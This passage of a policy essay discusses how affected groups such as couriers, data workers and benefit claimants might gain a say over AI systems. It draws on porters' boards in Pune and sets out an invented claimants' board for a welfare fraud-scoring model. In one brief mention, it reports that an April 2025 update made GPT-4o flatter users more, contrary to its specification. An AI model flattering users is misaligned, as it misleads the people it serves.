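Nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026. Instead of compensation, they want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

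If the suit succeeded, the companies would lose far more than $1.5 billion, and no large group of people would have had to organise. But it will be difficult to win. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, and the most serious harm here has not happened yet. An organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert resources to deal with the practice. A judge might also leave a question this large to legislators.

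Even an unsuccessful suit might force the companies to explain in court how their warnings fit with their products. But a nonprofit that sues in the public interest does so without a vote by members, and the court order it seeks would also affect people who depend on the technology, while rival developers in other countries could continue their work.

### Data centres

Companies can move data work to another country in weeks, but a data centre needs a specific site with enough electricity and often water. It also usually needs approval from local officials, who have to face their neighbours and voters. A few hundred residents can therefore delay a company that would ignore a petition from a million users.

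In January 2026 the energy news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 American data centre projects that developers had cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Google, for example, withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025 just before the city council was due to vote on it. Opposition may not have been the only reason for these cancellations, since developers also drop projects when they fail to secure power or customers.

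Residents have sometimes changed a project without stopping it. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the data centre city water. The developer went ahead outside the city and switched to a design that would use much less water for cooling. Saving water matters in a desert, but the change did much less for people who objected to the project's electricity demand.

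The pressure has also affected company policy. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills, to replace more water than it uses, and to stop asking for local property tax reductions. These promises could benefit residents of places that had never held a protest, but residents could not enforce them unless officials wrote them into a permit or contract.

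None of this gives residents a say in how the models behave. A planning authority can consider noise, water and traffic, but it usually cannot refuse a building because a welfare agency might use the computers inside to score claimants. A town that threatened to block a site could try to negotiate over such uses, but it would more likely ask for tax revenue or a new school. If it refused the site, the company could look for a town that needed the money more.

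### Who gains and who pays

Outside pressure tends to help people who already have money, records or scarce skills. The authors in the Anthropic case had registered copyrights, and homeowners near a proposed data centre know when the council meets. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that researchers and engineers at AI companies have scarce skills, which give them bargaining power that gig workers lack. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military AI project. Data workers would struggle to do this because developers can replace them much more easily.

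This objection is correct about who can act first, but others sometimes benefit. Kenyan moderators won a ruling that a court could hear claims against Meta, and later workers can rely on it. Turkopticon's engineers used their skills to help people with less power. But such help depends on shared interests. Engineers who support a limit on rejected tasks may have no opinion on the threshold for stopping benefits, or may want their employer to keep a profitable contract with the agency.

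The risk to third parties varies with the tactic. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding one song to a sample of playlists made a music system recommend that song more often, while other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. This suggests that the tactic does little harm to the quality of the service, but each extra recommendation for one musician still takes a place from another.

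The harm would be more serious in a welfare agency. Suppose an agency investigates the 1,000 claimants with the highest risk scores each month. If a campaign helped 200 of them lower their scores by changing their data, the agency would still carry out 1,000 investigations, but 200 would now fall on the next people on the list, who had not heard about the campaign. A lawsuit against the scoring rule, or a demand for fewer investigations, could help both groups.

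Strikes can also harm people who did nothing wrong. If moderators stop work, users may see more violent material, and a restaurant loses money when couriers refuse its orders. This doesn't make strikes illegitimate, since most labour law accepts some harm to customers so that workers can bargain. Organisers can still choose tactics that shift more of the harm to the company. Waste pickers in Pimpri Chinchwad kept collecting rubbish throughout their sit-in, so residents did not suffer for the contractors' fraud. Couriers can rarely do the same, because a platform loses money from a strike mainly when its customers don't get their meals.

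## Where the comparison with informal workers holds and where it fails

Couriers can press for better terms by refusing orders, but benefit claimants have nothing comparable to refuse. Anyone proposing a board like the porters' for claimants has to explain what would replace the porters' leverage. The comparison with informal workers depends on six conditions, including leverage, and none of the five groups clearly meets them all.

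### The argument in six premises

The argument starts from Pune, where porters got a real say in their pay through a tripartite board. It concludes that a similar board could give a dispersed affected group a say over an AI system, provided that six things are true:

1. The law can identify a party that benefits and charge it. For porters this is the merchant.
2. Somebody can list the group's members, as the boards' registers list porters.
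3. The group can interrupt something the paying party needs. Porters can leave goods on the truck.
4. The two sides can negotiate in terms both understand, such as rupees per sack.
5. A state has the authority to compel the paying party, and wants to use it.
6. The group's representatives answer to its members.

Fairwork, a research project on platform work, reports that organisers in India based their proposed gig-work law on the porters' Act, which had dealt with piecework and the lack of an employer decades earlier. WIEGO's (2023) study of Pune's waste pickers suggests that charging parties that do not employ the workers could set an important precedent.

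The porters themselves met the conditions only in part, because the registers miss many of them and the state chooses their representatives. Their boards did worst where the state lost interest or the union was weak, as one would expect from the argument. Leverage mattered too, although Chikarmane and Narayanan found that strikes were uncommon. It may be enough for merchants to know that porters could stop work.

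### How the five groups compare

| Premise | Delivery riders | Data workers | Benefit claimants | Speakers of a small language | People harmed by a system they never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party to charge | Yes, the platform | Partly, the developer benefits but a contractor pays them | Partly, the agency would pay with public money | Weak, the developer earns little from them | Varies, a landlord is easy to find but the maker of a fake image may not be |
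| A list of members | Yes, the platform has one | Partly, each contractor has its own | Yes, the agency has their details | Partly, a census may count them but won't publish names | Rarely, and victims may not want to be on one |
| Something to interrupt | Yes, if enough riders join | Partly, the work can move abroad | No | Little beyond new recordings | No |
| Terms both understand | Yes for pay, partly for the app's rules | Yes for pay per task | Yes, such as a limit on wrongly stopped payments | Partly, speakers can mark a test | Partly, such as a deadline for removing an image |
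| A state able and willing to compel | Able, but willingness varies | Rarely, the developer is often abroad | Able, but it would be compelling its own agency | Partly, if the language has a supportive government | Sometimes, mostly against local landlords and firms |
| Representatives who answer to members | Sometimes, where riders have unions | Sometimes, where they have associations | Rarely | Sometimes, through elected councils | Almost never |

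Delivery riders fit the comparison best, and much of what they want can be given a price. Anjali S. points out that porters once had to stack goods without pay, and that riders are paid for the kilometres they travel but not for the walk to the customer's door. A board could set a rate for that walk.

Claimants come second, which is more surprising because they don't work for anyone. The agency already has a list of them, it cannot move abroad, and the two sides could negotiate over a number. Their main problem is a lack of leverage, which courts can sometimes make up for. From 2014 the Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI to cross-reference databases and find possible benefit fraud. Civil rights activists challenged it in court (Vervloesem, 2020, in *Automating Society Report 2020*), and in 2020 judges in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life.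 Bogotá's waste pickers also won in court without having to stop work. But courts can only strike down what is unlawful, and they don't give claimants a say in what replaces it.

Claimants can also organise to some extent. In December 2021 a committee of Rotterdam's city council discussed a "Black Book" of benefit recipients' bad experiences and invited five of them to speak, according to Kersing (2026), though the five had no vote.

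Data workers resemble porters more than claimants do, since they are paid by the piece and some have formed unions. They still rank lower than claimants because nobody can collect a levy or enforce a pay rate unless a state has jurisdiction over the developer. A group that lacks bargaining power can sometimes rely on legal rights instead, but there is no obvious substitute for jurisdiction.

The comparison with informal workers is weakest overall for people who never used the system, but they fall into two groups. A tenant whom a landlord rejects because of a score is in much the same position as a claimant, since the screening company must have had her name to score her. A woman shown in a fake sexual image may not know who made it or with what software. A board would do little for her, and she would probably gain more from criminal law, quick removal of the image and a duty on developers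 to test for this misuse before release.

### A piece rate and a specification

A porter and a merchant can both check a piece rate by counting sacks. The porters' rules also entitle a porter to "disappointment money" if his assigned job doesn't start, and to a full day's wages if he waits more than two hours.

A specification is harder to negotiate because it is prose, and its effect depends on how the developer trains the model. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users more, contrary to OpenAI's own specification. If a group had negotiated that part of the specification, it would have lost what it had won even though the text had not changed.

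In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between such documents and models' behaviour. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used a language model to help write 20 test prompts for each. Each developer's model then judged whether its own answers complied with that developer's rules. The share judged compliant was 82 per cent for Anthropic, 76 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Google. Google's score is less comparable because its rules came from Sparrow, an older research chatbot. The researchers chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often the models broke the rules in ordinary use. Developers have since replaced the models, but the problem of interpretation remains.

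One OpenAI rule, for example, required the model to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording instead of its purpose. Two people negotiating that rule could easily have agreed on the wording while expecting opposite results.

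A group would therefore do better to negotiate over tests than over wording. Speakers of a small language could agree with a developer on 500 questions, a pass mark and a panel of speakers to grade the answers. The developer might train the model to pass that particular test, so the panel would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

Claimants have an easier task because a fraud model already has a threshold and the results they care about can be counted, such as how many honest people lose their payments. Somebody still has to decide which payments the agency stopped wrongly. If the agency decides this alone, claimants can't check its count, just as a porter can't check a merchant's count of the sacks if he isn't in the room.

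### Markets and borders

Moving work even a few kilometres can hurt porters. When Pune's railway goods yard moved from the city centre to Hadapsar, porters who had settled in the city found the journey difficult and eventually stopped working at the yard. Women also lost work when the wholesale markets moved to the outskirts in the late 1980s, because they could not manage the journey and the night hours.

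A developer can serve a country from a data centre on another continent. Governments can still regulate how the system is used by placing duties on whoever uses it locally, because a welfare agency, a landlord or a delivery platform cannot serve the same people from abroad. This helps delivery riders, benefit claimants and rejected tenants. It doesn't help data workers, whose work goes to a foreign customer, and it helps speakers of a small language only when a local organisation uses the model.

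A proposal published by openDemocracy would cover cross-border supply chains through an international agreement on living wages. Each country that ratified the agreement would set up a tribunal to hear disputes and impose duties on companies in the chain. This would be useful to data workers because a tribunal in the developer's own country could hear their claims. But that country would have to ratify the agreement first, and governments have been slow to ratify even the treaty on home work.

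A government could also bar developers that ignore a board from its market. The European Union is large enough for such a threat to work. If a country whose language has only 400,000 speakers made the same threat, the developer might withdraw, and the speakers would lose the service.

### Research on moving the boards to other trades

The most direct research on the question is Marshall and colleagues' study of whether the porters' model could cover gig workers, domestic workers and others. In 2022 they conducted 21 interviews about the Pune board and 17 about Aurangabad's, with porters, union representatives, officials and businesses. They concluded that little about the boards was specific to carrying loads and that delivery drivers could readily have a board of their own.

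The study gives five conditions for success:

- Workers and businesses both have organisations that can represent them.
- Both sides, especially business, believe the board is worth having.
- The board covers the whole sector, so that firms outside it cannot undercut those inside.
- Unions, businesses and independent auditors watch for corruption.
- The state appoints inspectors quickly and keeps them long enough to gain experience.

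For platform work, the researchers suggest either a tripartite board that runs its own app in place of a gig company, or a board inside each company with some control over its management. The second comes closer to giving workers control over software, since the board would be part of the company that designs it.

These conclusions are predictions, because the team studied only porters' boards, not boards in other trades. Attempts to transfer the model have been less encouraging. Maharashtra adapted it for security guards in *The Maharashtra Private Security Guards (Regulation of Employment and Welfare) Act, 1981*, and copied the power to appoint a one-person board. The state's board for domestic workers started in 2011 with a three-year term. After a short extension in 2014, the government appointed no new full board, according to NewsClick's *Absentee Board, No Aid For Domestic Workers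 in Maharashtra*. YUVA (2025) adds that even at its best, this kind of board provided only social protection and did not address working conditions.

National bodies with seats for each side have a mixed record too. Mondiaal FNV (2019), the international arm of a Dutch union federation, studied eight countries and found reasonably effective bodies only in India, Nepal and Rwanda. Those in the other five existed formally but did little in practice.

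Groups that aren't ready for a board can still benefit from less formal arrangements. WIEGO (2026) argues that research on negotiations between workers, employers and governments has overlooked the ways informal workers in Southeast Asia take part outside the official bodies. Horn's *Voice Regulation on the Informal Economy and New Forms of Work* describes South African wage boards in the 1930s, which held public hearings instead of negotiating. African unions had no seats on the industrial councils, but they used the hearings to raise their members' demands. This strengthened their membership and sometimes influenced the result. For claimants, who rarely have organisations, regular hearings might be a sensible first step.

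### Amsterdam's council of claimants

Amsterdam had something close to a claimants' board, but without binding power. Its Participatieraad, or participation council, had up to 15 members, both residents and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021 city staff showed the council Slimme Check ("Smart Check"), an algorithm for deciding which benefit applications needed further investigation. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop using it. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, members objected that age and some other factors were discriminatory, and that the city would process too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities.

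The developers removed some of the factors but continued, and the city tested the system from April to August 2023. The evaluation found that it seemed to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but could not establish whether it discriminated. An outside adviser recommended ending the project. In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April, by which time the participation council no longer existed.

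According to the website, participation played a crucial role. Participants' advice clearly changed the algorithm, but the project continued for another 20 months, and the inconclusive test for discrimination probably did more to end it. But a council with a permanent veto would have prevented the trial that showed a fall in wrongly flagged applications. This is a good reason to give a board only a temporary power to suspend, linked to testing.

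### An invented board for a benefits agency

Suppose a regional agency pays 200,000 people an average of $800 a month. A model scores their claims, and each month officials investigate the 1,000 highest-scoring claims. They find money to recover in 300 cases, averaging $2,000 each. In another 100, they stop payments to people who have done nothing wrong and later restore the payments.

The board would have 13 members. Claimants would elect five and could remove them, and the agency would appoint another five. An ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against public bodies, would choose three independent members. These three would fill the role that the government normally has as the third party on a tripartite board, because here the government runs the system. The company that supplies the model could attend but not vote.

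The agency would pay the board a levy of 0.1 per cent of its benefit spending, on top of the benefits. This is $1.92 million a year, or $9.60 per claimant. Total spending is a safer base than the number of investigations, because a levy on each investigation would give the board more money when the agency investigated more people. The agency would keep paying for two years after withdrawing the model, so the board could end the system without immediately losing its income.

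| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Six staff, including analysts and a lawyer | $660,000 |
| Independent re-checks of 4,000 claims at $120 each | $480,000 |
| Help for claimants with appeals | $250,000 |
| Grants to claimants' organisations | $200,000 |
| Elections every two years | $150,000 |
| Members' pay, interpreters and childcare | $80,000 |
| Outside audit | $50,000 |
| Reserve | $50,000 |
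| **Total** | **$1,920,000** |

The law would have to state that members' pay doesn't reduce their benefits. Otherwise claimants could lose money by serving.

**Right to test.** The board's analysts could run the model on real and made-up claims and see any change to it 30 days in advance. Every three months, outside reviewers would re-examine 500 of the 3,000 claims that officials had investigated and 500 that they had not. If officials were wrongly stopping payments in 10 per cent of investigations, the first sample would show this to within about 2.5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to show that the agency had broken a 5 per cent limit. The second sample would help show whether the model picked out people with irregular incomes more often than their errors justified.

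Setting the limit on wrongly stopped payments would take seven votes. Six votes, such as those of the claimants and one independent member, could suspend the agency's use of the model for 30 days. Seven could extend the suspension to six months, after which the legislature would have to decide. During a suspension, officials could still act on specific evidence, and would choose other claims to investigate at random. If random investigations recovered money in 100 cases out of 1,000 instead of 300, each month of suspension would cost the public $400,000. Officials would also investigate 200 more honest people, but would have to keep paying them while investigating.

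A claimant could appeal to a reviewer outside the agency, who would have 14 days to decide, and payments would continue until the decision. If three appeals in a quarter succeeded for the same reason, the board would have to examine the rule behind them. Karnataka's law makes no such link between individual complaints and the rule that caused them. The agency could challenge a suspension before a tribunal, whereas no court may question a porters' board's order on money owed.

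### Four known failures

| Failure | Safeguard | What the safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant seats | The agency cannot use the model if a late election leaves claimants' seats empty for 60 days | $400,000 for each month of delay after that |
| Low registration | The agency's records enrol everyone automatically | A sensitive list, and members who may take no interest |
| Closed entry | All claimants can vote and stand, and nobody serves more than two terms | The loss of experienced representatives |
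| Unspent money | The board hires its own staff, and claimants share any reserve above $960,000 | Weaker outside control of hiring, and less money for a long court case |

Suppose a new minister delays the election, and the claimants' seats stay empty for five months. Under the porters' Act, an official could have taken over the board. Here, the agency would lose the use of its model for the last three months, at a cost of $1.2 million, so the minister would have a good reason to hold the election. Claimants who disliked the model might refuse to stand so that the agency couldn't use it. The ombudsman could then fill the seats by lot from claimants willing to serve, although nobody would have voted for them.

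Automatic enrolment would reach far more people than the porters' registers do, but it would miss some of those most affected. Amsterdam's algorithm assessed applications, so a list of current claimants would omit people whom officials had wrongly refused. Adding 40,000 recent applicants to the electoral roll would cost another $60,000 per election, or about $30,000 a year from the reserve. Turnout could still be low, and if only 16,000 people voted, the agency would say that the representatives spoke for hardly anyone.

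Term limits would stop a small group from keeping the seats. But new representatives would face agency staff who had worked with the system for years, so they would depend heavily on the board's own analysts.

If the state could block hiring and kept three of the six posts empty, the board would leave $330,000 a year unspent. Sharing out that money would give each claimant $1.65, which would not replace a working analyst. The power to hire therefore matters more than the limit on the reserve. The board should also have to publish its accounts. When Chikarmane and Narayanan requested information from the porters' boards, only one supplied it. Most did not reply, and several said the freedom of information law didn't apply to them.

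None of these safeguards would give claimants a union like the porters' in Pune, and Marshall and colleagues found that a board cannot make up for the lack of one. The $200,000 in grants would help claimants' organisations, but that comes to only a dollar per claimant.

### The agency's objections

Merchants sit on the porters' boards and vote on what they must pay, which is a precedent for letting claimants vote on the rules for investigating them. An agency could reasonably object that the people it investigates shouldn't set those rules, but claimants would have five of the 13 votes, and no member would decide an individual case. Honest claimants also have reason to want fraud caught, since it makes the public less willing to pay for benefits.

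Officials will also worry that testing would teach people how to cheat, but the board's analysts could keep exact weights and thresholds confidential. An agency can still disclose much else about its model. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, Amsterdam disclosed that its model used 15 data points and past cases, that it had analysed the model for bias, and that an employee checked the results.

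Suspending a model could also make claimants worse off, because officials have prejudices too. Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's trial, saw the system as a chance to remove bias as well as improve efficiency, according to the Pulitzer Center. The board should therefore apply the same tests to officials' choices, and drop a suspension if those choices turn out to be worse than the model's.

The objection about cost is harder to answer. In this example the investigations recover $7.2 million a year, and the board would cost more than a quarter of that. If it only halved the 1,200 wrongly stopped payments a year, it would spend $3,200 to prevent each one. A law requiring the agency to keep paying people during an investigation would prevent most of them for much less. Some of the board's costs would hardly grow with the agency, since 4,000 re-checks are about as informative for two million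 claimants as for 200,000. A national board could therefore probably manage with half the levy rate.

A legislature should probably pass the simple payment rule anyway. Unlike the rule, the board could find harms nobody had foreseen. Heikkila reported that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud, and tens of thousands of people became victims. One mother spent nine years dealing with the consequences. Compensation has since cost the state billions of euros. A board might not have prevented this, but it would have had the authority to examine the cases together years earlier.

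The agency's best objection is that voters have already elected a government to decide how to run the benefits system. A merchant who loses a vote on a porters' board loses some of his own money, but here six people could vote to interrupt a public policy at taxpayers' expense. The time limit partly answers this objection, because the legislature can restore the model after six months at most. It would have to do so in a public vote, with the test results available. But claimants are a small and often unpopular minority, and a legislature could well vote for the model knowing how many honest people it would harm.
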